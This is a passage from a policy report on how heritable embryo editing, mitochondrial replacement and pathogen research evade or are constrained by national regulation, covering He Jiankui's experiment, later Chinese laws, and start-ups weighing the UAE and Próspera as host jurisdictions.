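Clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine were advertising mitochondrial replacement as a fertility treatment in 2026, according to an investigation in Nature that BioNews summarised in July. They charged more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. The investigation found no high-quality studies to justify using the technique to treat infertility. Costa-Borges himself warned that the Greek study was small and had no control group.

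The advertising reaches patients in countries where clinics cannot offer the treatment. Tracey Sainsbury, a British fertility counsellor, told BioNews that more patients were asking about it, believing it resembled ICSI, a routine form of IVF in which an embryologist injects a sperm into the egg.

Like stem-cell clinics, the clinics that sell mitochondrial replacement have desperate customers and make confident claims on their websites, but their procedure takes more skill. An embryologist has to move the chromosomes from one living egg to another without damaging either, and the clinic needs egg donors, so fewer clinics can do this than can inject cells from fat. Still, the procedure has spread from Kyiv to at least three other countries, which suggests that these requirements are not a very high barrier.

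Buyers also know less about the risk to the child. BioEdge's *Mitochondrial donation* (October 2025) reported a concern that the procedure could itself cause disease. One theory is that a donor's mitochondria may work badly with another woman's nuclear DNA. Such combinations impaired movement or learning in some mouse studies, but improved metabolism and lengthened life in others. Hyslop and colleagues point out that parents of very different ancestry have always produced new combinations, with no sign of harm to their children.

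### Whether the United States should allow trials

Macintosh argues that the rider hurts the people it should protect. Infertile Americans cannot join a trial at home, so they will go abroad. Congress may then try to punish them, but some would travel anyway. A few parents might go to prison, and their children might grow up with the stigma of an illegal conception. Macintosh wants Congress to lift the rider and let the FDA receive applications.

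Critics reply that the benefit is unproven and the child bears the risk. Richard Anderson, a professor of reproductive science at Edinburgh, told BioNews that extending the technique from mitochondrial disease to infertility was "a very large leap", and that the reported cases had not been part of controlled trials. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* describes the work in Ukraine and Greece as uncontrolled experiments.

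Macintosh overstates the evidence by writing that recent studies show the technique helps women with poor eggs and repeated IVF failures. A study without a control group cannot show that, and the Ukrainian team found no benefit in older women. The lack of controlled trials is the critics' strongest point, but it is also a good reason to lift the rider. The FDA could then require years of follow-up and a comparison with another round of ordinary IVF. A clinic in the Bahamas has little reason to pay for either. The FDA could also reject poor applications on their merits, which it cannot do while the rider bars it from accepting any.

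The case is strongest for women with mitochondrial disease, because their children could benefit from the procedure as well as bear its risks. When the procedure is used to treat infertility, the child bears the risks without any medical benefit. Congress could exempt trials for mitochondrial disease and keep the rest of the rider, including its block on embryo editing. This would not help most of Darwin Life's intended customers, but it would let a couple like Zhang's patients seek treatment legally in the United States.

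## How the 2018 gene-edited baby experiment escaped oversight

The guidelines that China's health ministry issued in 2003, after John Zhang's failed triplet pregnancy, also forbade gene editing as an infertility treatment. Yet the first gene-edited babies were born in China, in October 2018. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, by the journalist Jon Cohen (2019), reports that about 60 people outside the research team knew or suspected what was happening.

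The scientist responsible was He Jiankui (family name He), a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Two Americans mentored him, and he had a public relations man and a plan to win public support around the world.

### An edit meant to block HIV

Heritable editing usually relies on CRISPR, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen spot. The cell repairs the cut, and an imperfect repair can disable the gene there. But CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the cell sometimes makes an unintended repair. An embryo can also end up with the edit in only some of its cells, which biologists call mosaicism.

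He Jiankui wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Drugs kept the men's infections under control, and a laboratory can wash the virus out of sperm before fertilisation, so the babies had little risk of catching HIV from their fathers. The edit was supposed to protect the children from infection later in life and from the stigma their parents had suffered.

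Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, told him by email that the experiment risked the child's health without meeting a real medical need, and that it was "feeding fear about HIV". Mello was right, because embryo editing was unsafe and people already had safe ways to avoid HIV.

On November 28, 2018, He Jiankui presented his data at a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. His slides showed that the edit had worked in one of the twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, but that the other still had an unedited copy of the gene and so would not be protected. He also revealed that a second woman was pregnant.

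A Chinese court later confirmed that three edited babies had been born. Of the other six couples, one dropped out and five did not conceive, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). No outside scientist has published an examination of the children, and Johnson and Bowman found very little public information about their health.

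### The checks inside China

The health ministry could revoke a fertility clinic's licence for breaking the 2003 rules, but that penalty didn't threaten a university biophysicist. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, point out that violating the ban carried no specific charge or sentence. Officials often punished breaches of such rules with only a warning or a notice of criticism. China's early stem-cell rules had a similar weakness.

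He Jiankui held his first consent meeting on the university's campus on June 10, 2017, when he and a colleague took two couples through the forms in 50 minutes. The university said it was unaware of the project, and its leaders may well have been, since a meeting with four visitors is unlikely to attract attention. They called for international experts to investigate independently, but no such inquiry had taken place by August 2019, so nobody had tested the university's account.

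Ethics approval should have been the main safeguard. In March 2017, He Jiankui applied to the ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen. In the application, he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera and compared the project to IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. The application had seven signatures. After news of the experiment broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met to discuss the application and that somebody had probably forged the signatures.

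Official investigators and prosecutors both said that the ethics papers were fake. But Jon Cohen notes that the investigators released no proof, and that the chairman of the hospital's ethics committee had once been a director of He Jiankui's company Direct Genomics. Zou and colleagues write that the committee failed to follow the regulations, which would mean that a real committee did its job badly. The court tried the case in private and published no judgment, so outsiders cannot determine whether the papers were fake.

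In both versions, nobody outside the hospital had to confirm the approval. National and regional ethics committees only gave policy advice. Members of hospital committees often held several other posts and had no training in the work.

China does not allow people with HIV to have assisted reproduction, so the fertility clinic's blood test should have ruled out every couple in the trial. The clinic did not check whose blood it was testing. He Jiankui had other people take the tests in the volunteers' place, according to China Daily's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019).

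Johnson and Bowman found that most reports suggest the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know about the editing. But Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, who were convicted with He Jiankui, came from medical institutions in the province, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), so at least some people in the medical system knew. HarMoniCare denied any part in the procedures and said the babies were not born there.

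A public register of trials lets outsiders object before a trial begins, but He Jiankui put his trial on China's official register only after the fact. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the entry and broke the story on the eve of the Hong Kong summit, about a month after the twins were born. This spoiled a plan to announce the births a month or two later, together with a scientific paper.

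It is still unclear who paid for the experiment. The investigators said that He Jiankui raised the money himself, but Johnson and Bowman cite a report in the medical news outlet STAT about documents that suggest the Chinese government may have funded it. Shenzhen had reportedly given him $6 million in 2012 to set up his laboratory and business, and some of that money may have indirectly supported the experiment. If the funding was private, limits on public funding could not have stopped him.

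Several journals rejected He Jiankui's paper, and none published it. Journals review a study after it is finished, so they could deny him credit for the work, but only when it was too late to protect the children. The threat of rejection might deter a scientist who expects it, but He Jiankui seems to have expected praise.

### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist, compiled a list of about 60 people who knew about or suspected the gene-editing experiment. It included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

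Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, sat in on the first consent meeting. The Associated Press reported that Deem "absolutely" thought the volunteers understood the risks. Deem's lawyers later said that he had not met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos were edited. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist who also attended the meeting, told Jon Cohen that he and Deem had been chatting about something else.

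Others objected, but only in private. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, said he advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper approval. When Quake heard about the pregnancy in April 2018, he called it "quite an achievement". Mello responded to the same news by saying he would rather not be kept informed. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour in January 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked He Jiankui out of it. By then the trial had been running for months, and one attempt to transfer an edited embryo had failed.

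Jon Cohen's account mentions nobody who alerted the Chinese health authorities or the public. This is surprising, because one person is enough to reveal a secret. If each of 60 people had independently had a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them keeping quiet would have been about 5%. For that chance to reach 50%, each person's chance of raising the alarm would have had to be just over 1%.

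Each person's chance of reporting the experiment was not really independent of the others', and some people only suspected it or found out late. Still, scientists are used to keeping unpublished work confidential, and an American professor would not have known whom to call in Shenzhen. Some may also have assumed that a more senior colleague was dealing with the matter. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who had tried to dissuade He Jiankui, said afterwards that "everyone ran for the exits".

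The geneticist George Church argued that China's government must have known all along because the country has the world's best surveillance. There is some evidence that a local official knew. In a text message, He Jiankui said he had discussed the timing of the announcement with "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to He identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. Xie did not answer Jon Cohen's questions. But a district official's knowledge would not show that the national government knew, and the government may not have read He's email even if it could.

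### Whether the experiment had moved abroad

He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in his own country, which had already banned what he was doing. He returned there in 2012, after a doctorate at Rice and research at Stanford, attracted by Shenzhen's generous support for start-ups. Scientists had only just shown that June that CRISPR could work as an editing tool, and the investigators dated the start of his project to June 2016, four years later, so he did not go back to escape American rules.

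Zou and colleagues report that some people call the experiment "ethical dumping", which means moving unethical research from countries with strict scrutiny to countries with less. The term fits Deem better than He Jiankui, if Deem did take an active part, since the FDA could not have considered such a trial in Texas. The team had other overseas members, but the experiment would probably have gone ahead without any of its foreign members, because the main scientist, the patients and the money all seem to have been in China already.

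He Jiankui planned to take the next stage abroad. In August 2017 he asked Steve Lombardi, an American business consultant, to find investors for a company that would offer "genetic medical tourism" in China or in Thailand, where the rules might be less strict. Several investors wanted to hear more, but He Jiankui withdrew in January 2018, before Lombardi could arrange a meeting.

He Jiankui then turned to John Zhang, who had made the three-person embryo in New York. They met at Zhang's clinic in August 2018 to discuss opening a clinic together in China. That October, according to one of Jon Cohen's sources, they took the idea to officials in Hainan, the island that was courting medical tourists. The scandal ended the collaboration a month later. Zhang at first said he barely knew He Jiankui. After Cohen presented him with details of their meetings, Zhang conceded that they had discussed a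 clinic but described the talks as mostly academic.

### Weak enforcement or permissive law

The experiment is better evidence of weak enforcement than of permissive law. Johnson and Bowman report that inspection of Chinese fertility clinics had not kept up with their growth, and that some forbidden services were still being sold. In 2019 Alta Charo, an American bioethicist on a World Health Organization (WHO) panel, expected the greatest difficulty in middle-income countries that had traditionally been lax in enforcing their rules. In Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up*, she cited the spread of stem-cell clinics as a precedent.

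But the law was partly at fault, because it contained no serious penalty for inspectors to impose. Detection was also poor in the United States, as the FDA's late response to John Zhang had shown. Both countries relied on scientists to tell regulators what they were doing.

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he too wanted to make babies with a disabled CCR5 gene. He planned to treat women whose HIV did not respond to drugs and who might infect the fetus. This was a better medical reason than He Jiankui's, though critics still thought the risks far too high. By July he had become interested instead in an inherited form of deafness, and he was in touch with at least one couple who might take part.

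Russian law was much vaguer than Chinese law. A 2012 health ministry order listed the procedures that fertility clinics could offer and did not mention gene editing. In October 2019 the ministry took this omission to mean that it could not approve the work, and called editing babies premature. Johnson and Bowman note that this did not specifically make the practice illegal. Rebrikov had earlier hinted that he might go ahead without permission, but he now said he would wait, and he continued his laboratory research. According to Zou and colleagues, he had still not tried to edit babies by 2025.

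A vague order in Russia was enough to stop Rebrikov, although a clear ban in China had failed to prevent the births. The main difference was probably that Rebrikov announced his plans, which gave the ministry four months to respond and drew international attention. He had also seen the damage to He Jiankui's reputation, though He Jiankui was not sentenced to prison until two months after Rebrikov backed down.

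Regulators cannot count on the next scientist to announce a plan. Henry Greely told the Financial Times that "hundreds, if not thousands" of scientists could have done the experiment given "the money and stupidity", according to a summary of *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026). This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. If there were 1,000 such scientists, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%.

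### Prison and new Chinese laws

On November 29, 2018, the Chinese government ordered He Jiankui's team to stop its work, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). The university dismissed He in January 2019, on the day the investigators published their findings. On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. The authorities also barred all three from assisted reproduction and public research money.

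The charge was practising medicine without a licence. Johnson and Bowman report that two Chinese bioethicists, Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu, thought prosecutors chose it because no other criminal provision fitted. The charge suited the case poorly, because it would not have covered a licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing.

China closed that gap in stages. New penalties in 2019 included fines of up to $15,000 and a five-year research ban for scientists, while institutions could lose their medical licences. A fine of that size would do little to deter someone with rich investors, but in December 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The sentence can reach seven years in serious cases, whereas the old charge allowed up to ten, but only if the unlicensed treatment caused serious harm. The new crime applies to doctors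 as well, and prosecutors do not have to wait for a child to fall ill.

The government also tried to repair ethics review by setting up a national ethics committee for science in 2021 and issuing broader review rules in 2023. Under guidelines from July 2024, clinical research on heritable editing is "irresponsible and not allowed" at present, but China could consider it once the safety problems are solved and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues see these guidelines as friendlier to innovation than earlier policy.

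A recent death suggests that hospital review is still weak. In March 2025, a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died within days of receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment, for which her parents had paid $860,000. The treatment targeted her brain, so the edits were not heritable. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) reports that the hospital approved the treatment before seeing test results that showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. The consent form did not mention the risk of death.

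The researchers published their laboratory findings a year later without disclosing the girl's death. The public learned of it from the journal *Science* in July 2026, and a Shanghai government investigation confirmed the lapses in November. The lead scientist lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). China now punishes implanting an edited embryo much more severely, but it may still depend on journalists to detect violations.

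### The WHO and the argument over a moratorium

The WHO set up an expert committee on human genome editing in 2018, and one of its first proposals was an open international register of clinical studies, which funders and publishers would require scientists to use. In July 2019, a month after Rebrikov's announcement, the WHO's director-general said that regulators in every country should allow no further work on heritable editing until they had properly considered its implications. The committee's 2021 report proposed shared ethical principles and ways for countries to govern the technology together, but each country could decide what to adopt.

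A compulsory register would make it harder to work in secret with a funder's money. It would be less effective against a scientist who pays for the work personally and doesn't need a journal until after the babies are born.

Many scientists wanted a moratorium. In March 2019 a group from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed in Nature that countries voluntarily ban all clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to proceed would announce its intention, allow perhaps two years for public discussion, and establish that its society broadly agreed. The US National Institutes of Health supported the idea. In April, 62 scientists and industry figures asked the US government to lead a binding global moratorium. They had received no answer by October.

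Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, opposed a moratorium because she thought it would shut down discussion. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired the WHO committee, asked who would have the authority to impose one, how anyone would enforce it and who would decide when it ended. Konstantin Severinov, a biologist working in Moscow and New Jersey, doubted that all Russian scientists would listen to Americans.

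Hamburg's questions are hard to answer for a binding global moratorium, but most of them don't apply to the voluntary version, since each government would use its own laws. Doudna's objection seems weaker, because the proposal set aside time for the discussion she wanted.

A moratorium would probably not have stopped He Jiankui. China's rules already prohibited the experiment indefinitely, and he had ignored direct advice from scientists he admired. Charo, who had helped write an influential 2017 report on gene editing for the US National Academies, made this point. The report said trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. Two days before his talk in Hong Kong, He Jiankui told Charo that he had complied with all the criteria.

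Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, thinks the report helped bring about the experiment by failing to set a clear limit. Richard Hynes, who co-wrote the report, called that "straining the facts". The report did not permit editing healthy embryos to protect against an avoidable infection, but its vague criteria were easier to misread than a clear prohibition would have been. A clear prohibition might also have made it easier for one of the 60 people who knew about the experiment to report it.

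Scientific bodies have since moved towards conditional acceptance of heritable gene editing. In 2020 a commission of American and British academies concluded that the most acceptable first use would be to prevent a serious single-gene disease, for parents who had no other way to have a healthy child genetically related to them both. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

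### He Jiankui since prison

He Jiankui left prison in 2022. The next year, a reporter found him in a mostly empty shared office on the edge of Beijing, according to Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023). He was working on a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, but has published no results. He now also talks about editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

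He Jiankui has given conflicting accounts of his work and refuses to name his backers. In 2024 he told a Japanese newspaper that he had resumed research on human embryos within international rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos* (2024). The next year he told Connolly, a writer for The Spectator, that he was not using human embryos for the moment and would not implant another edited one until it was legal and society accepted it. WIRED's *BABY MAKER* describes an independent laboratory in south Beijing. But in an interview excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he admitted that he had no laboratory in Beijing, although he had posted photographs online that suggested he did.

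This time he has talked openly about working abroad. He told Connolly about plans for a laboratory in Austin, Texas. He also pointed to South Africa, whose government has spoken of the "significant potential" of gene editing, according to Al-Sibai in *Rogue Scientist Who Gene-Hacked Human Babies Gear Up for More Human Experiments*. He says the Chinese government has confiscated his passport, so for now he cannot go to either place. Confiscating a passport prevents relocation more directly than an extraterritorial law does, but it does not stop the start-ups elsewhere that now want to make edited babies.

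## Companies looking for a country that allows embryo editing

At least three American start-ups drew attention in 2025 for their interest in editing human embryos, and one of them, Preventive, has looked for a host country. The spending rider that blocks trials of mitochondrial replacement in the United States also effectively bars anyone there from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. As of early December 2026, none of the start-ups had announced a pregnancy, and the only publicly known children from edited embryos were the three from He Jiankui's experiment. There could be unannounced pregnancies, since that experiment showed they can be kept secret.

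### What the companies say they will do

Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist trained in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley, founded Preventive in San Francisco in 2025. He raised about $30 million, the largest known investment in heritable editing, according to an MIT Technology Review story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The backers include Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In a launch post quoted in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Harrington said the company's mission was to research whether the newest editing tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions in future children. The mission includes no date for a baby.

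*Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that Preventive was working towards the birth of an edited child, and that executives had privately said they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Long said that Harrington called the report inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until its research had shown the technique to be safe. The search for a host country is less disputed. Harrington said the company was being forced to look outside the United States, according to EnterpriseAM.

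Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who was briefly He Jiankui's partner, founded Manhattan Genomics, which was initially called Manhattan Project. Michigan Public (2025) described it as the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It stopped work at the end of 2025. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical article from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Tie's co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, blamed their split on a separate entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, but does not explain what the entity was for.

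In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and described itself as "solely focused on research". It plans to make editing more accurate and to check early embryos for unintended changes. It also intends to offer mitochondrial replacement if new laws allow it.

Tie's legal strategy relies on state "right to try" laws, which let patients use some experimental treatments. The strategy looks weak because federal drug law still applies and the rider prevents the phase 1 trial that these laws generally require.

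Bootstrap Bio openly advertises enhancement. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the company asks on its website why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes, and cites Bloomberg for the company's ambition to edit embryos. Co-founder Chase Denecke suggested on a podcast that the company might run trials in Próspera, a business zone in Honduras. Those trials would edit adults' genes, so they would not produce an edited baby.

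### What a company needs from a host country

Many countries have no clear position on heritable editing, but even where no law bans it, a company's clinic needs a license. A health ministry can also treat editing as forbidden when the law doesn't address it, as Russia's did with Denis Rebrikov.

Finding doctors would probably be easier. An embryologist can inject CRISPR into an egg along with the sperm, so a good IVF laboratory already has much of the equipment and skill needed. Patients could fly in, as they do for stem-cell treatment. Long told KQED that her team could not find out whether Preventive would bring clients from the United States.

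American parents could probably bring the child home, since the rider creates no crime for parents. A woman could return while pregnant, as John Zhang's patient did. A baby born abroad would normally qualify for citizenship through its American parents, even if its genes had been edited. Bringing home a frozen edited embryo would be riskier, because the FDA treated Zhang's embryo as an unlicensed biological drug.

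A patent licence could restrict a company even in a permissive country. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and prime editing, both newer forms of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Preventive's team includes a co-inventor of prime editing, but that does not give the company permission to use it in a pregnancy. Preventive would need different licence terms, another tool or a country where Broad has no relevant patent.

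### What the United Arab Emirates allows

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was reportedly on Preventive's shortlist. Long told KQED that embryo editing is legal there, but the published rules only partly support that claim.

Article 14 of the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. (7) of 2019 On the Medically Assisted Reproduction* prohibits fertility centres from making "non-therapeutic genetic modifications" to eggs and embryos. It does not mention therapeutic modifications, so a lawyer could argue that a centre may correct a disease gene. But Article 14 also requires embryo research to follow the government's detailed regulations, set out in *Cabinet Resolution No. (64) of 2020*. These prohibit centres from doing embryo research that involves any change to the human genome, has a commercial purpose, or aims to select genetic traits for reproduction.

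A company could try to call its first pregnancy treatment instead of research, but it would then face other conditions:

- The health minister decides which reproductive techniques centres may use. Local health authorities can add new ones, but only within the law's limits.
- A specialist must certify that the procedure poses no danger to the life of the woman or the fetus and no serious harm to their health, "within the medically accepted scope". An honest doctor would find that hard to sign for an edited embryo.
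- The couple must have proof that they cannot conceive naturally. Read strictly, this excludes fertile couples who carry a genetic disease, the same problem that Mexico's Article 56 created for Zhang. The law does allow centres to test embryos for hereditary diseases, so officials may read the condition more generously.
- The centre must tell the couple its realistic pregnancy rate for similar cases, which a centre attempting its first case does not have.

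Anyone who uses an unapproved technique or breaks Article 14 risks two to five years in prison, a fine of 500,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $272,000), or both. The law applies in free zones, and no emirate can override these provisions with its own rules.

Splitting the procedure between countries would also be difficult. A centre can import embryos for a legally married couple, but both the sending and receiving centres must hold licences. A company would therefore still need another country to license the clinic that edited the embryos, and the difficulty of finding one is why it went to the UAE.

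Little evidence suggests that lawmakers meant to attract this business. According to Gulf News' *Draft law on assisted reproduction approved in the UAE*, they wanted to encourage scientific research while keeping the existing ban on non-therapeutic modification. Still, the cabinet writes the regulations and could presumably relax the research ban without a new law. This may be the country's main attraction for a well-funded company, which would have to persuade a few senior officials instead of a legislature. Until they agree, Preventive could not lawfully do its research in an Emirati fertility centre.

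### How Próspera attracts medical companies

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, competes for business by letting companies choose their rules. It was set up under a 2013 law that gave such zones wide powers to govern themselves. A company in a regulated industry can adopt the rules of a foreign country on an approved list or propose its own, and it must carry liability insurance. The zone gains fees, investment and visitors, while the company avoids years of waiting for a national regulator's approval.

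Gene-therapy companies have used the offer. Minicircle, an American firm, has sold an injection there for about $25,000 that is supposed to build muscle and slow ageing. Its customers have included the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Another company, Unlimited Bio, has tested gene therapies for ageing in the zone. These treatments are for adults, who can consent to the risks and do not pass the changes to their children.

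The zone's legal status is uncertain. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera's parent company argues that investment treaties guarantee its rules for 50 years, and is seeking nearly $11 billion from Honduras in arbitration. Próspera was still operating after the court's decision. A company selling one-day injections can tolerate this uncertainty, but it is a bigger problem for anyone editing embryos responsibly, because doctors would need to follow the children for decades.

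The FDA accepts foreign studies that it did not supervise if they followed good clinical practice, including independent ethical review, and its inspectors can check the data. Bootstrap Bio could therefore in principle use an adult trial in Próspera to support an American application. A trial of edited embryos would not help in the same way, however well the company ran it, because of the rider. Its results would be useful mainly for attracting customers abroad or persuading Congress to lift the rider.

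### What editing can do in 2026

In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried ordinary CRISPR on embryos that had a mutation that causes blindness, made with sperm from men who carried it. After CRISPR cut the DNA, many of the embryos lost large pieces of a chromosome or the whole chromosome (The New York Times, June 2026).

In June 2026 Egli's team posted a study that used base editing, which changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands, on single-cell human embryos. They altered PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which make a fetal form of haemoglobin that can compensate for the faulty adult form in sickle cell disease. The edits were relatively efficient, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Nathan Treff, a co-author who works for the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics, said the biggest success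 was that editing had not given the embryos the wrong number of chromosomes. That removes one of the worst problems of the 2020 experiment, but the team still called clinical use premature.

Mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different edits, remains a serious obstacle because a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and the rest may differ. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error, scattered at random, a test of five cells will miss it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The real risk could be higher, because laboratories usually take the cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta and not the child.

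More accurate editing would reduce this problem. Undark reports that in a recent study of prime editing in ordinary body cells, unintended insertions and deletions occurred less than once in 500 edits. Nobody has shown that prime editing would be as accurate in embryos, and Egli told Undark that researchers had not tested base editors extensively in them. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos in a laboratory in Oregon, thought that a dedicated company could solve mosaicism for specific diseases in a few years, at great expense.

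### The case for and against the companies

The companies argue that it is better to correct a disease before it does harm. Harrington says that treating a sick adult "usually cannot reverse the damage", in a statement quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). Gene therapies for patients often cost millions of dollars, while Harrington has suggested that embryo editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle. Editing the embryo would also protect the child's descendants.

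Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, replies that parents already have a safe alternative. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when a child inherits two, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease. The chance that four embryos all have it is one in 256, so the couple can nearly always choose a healthy one.

Embryo selection fails when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the gene. This is the best medical case for editing, but a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. At $5,000 each, treating them all would bring in less than $60,000 a year, and Preventive would need about 500 years to take in as much as it has raised. The need is greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where thousands of couples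 may be certain to have children with sickle cell mutations, but few of them could pay an American start-up to treat them abroad.

A company with investors will therefore want to treat more people. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, would start with the rare cases but could later accept editing for older women who have only a few embryos, some of them faulty. Clinics would usually have to edit before they could tell which embryos were faulty, so they would expose healthy ones to the risks too.

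Enhancement could be a much larger market than disease prevention. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that heritable editing was useful only for enhancement, because embryo selection already prevents most of the same diseases. Preventive says it is interested only in disease, but Armstrong has privately discussed using a set of technologies in IVF clinics to improve traits such as bone density, according to KQED. Tie also limits her company to severe disease. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she answered that the technology was not ready, in an exchange excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026). Intelligence depends on many genes with small effects, so no company can yet reliably increase it by editing embryos, but stem-cell clinics have done good business without reliable results.

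Ben Hurlbut, the historian who criticised the American academies' 2017 report, worries that some parents would edit their children's genes reluctantly. A parent who has suffered racial discrimination, for example, might feel obliged to change a child's skin colour. Supporters of editing point to a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of those countries also considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

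In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) responded to Egli's results by calling for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Berry thought that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but three gene- and cell-therapy organisations estimated in May 2025 that researchers would need much more than a decade just to understand the risks. Few start-ups could wait that long for their first patient, so their investors have a strong reason to prefer a country that requires less evidence.

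## Whether pathogen research moved abroad when US funding stopped

The US government has twice since 2014 stopped funding experiments that could make dangerous pathogens worse. These limits left the work legal, unlike the spending rider that blocks embryo editing, so a virologist who lost an American grant could look for other money at home or abroad. The dates don't fit well with the popular account that the 2014 pause sent risky coronavirus research to Wuhan, but nobody has measured how much pathogen research moved.

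### Who the limits bind

Taken literally, "gain-of-function research" covers much harmless work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the term entered public debate in 2011 because of two studies of H5N1 bird flu funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). US policies then narrowed the term to work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

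Supporters of this work argue that viruses mutate anyway, so it helps to know in advance which changes to watch for and which vaccines to prepare. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it from birds, and a strain that spread easily between people could be catastrophic. Opponents reply that a laboratory accident could cause the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent, and that safer methods would produce most of the benefits.

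Some American rules apply to all laboratories, regardless of who funds them. For example, anyone who keeps a pathogen on the government's list of "select agents" must register, and 226 organisations were registered in 2023. But the rules specific to gain-of-function research are conditions on federal grants, so they don't cover privately funded work or foreign laboratories that take no American money. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

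### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

Scientists began the first pause themselves on January 20, 2012, when Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and flu researchers from around the world agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to wait 60 days, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from the Minnesota infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports that they modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s.

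The pause lasted a year. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reported that 40 scientists declared it over in January 2013 because its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others. They would resume work only where governments had set clear rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not yet set such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

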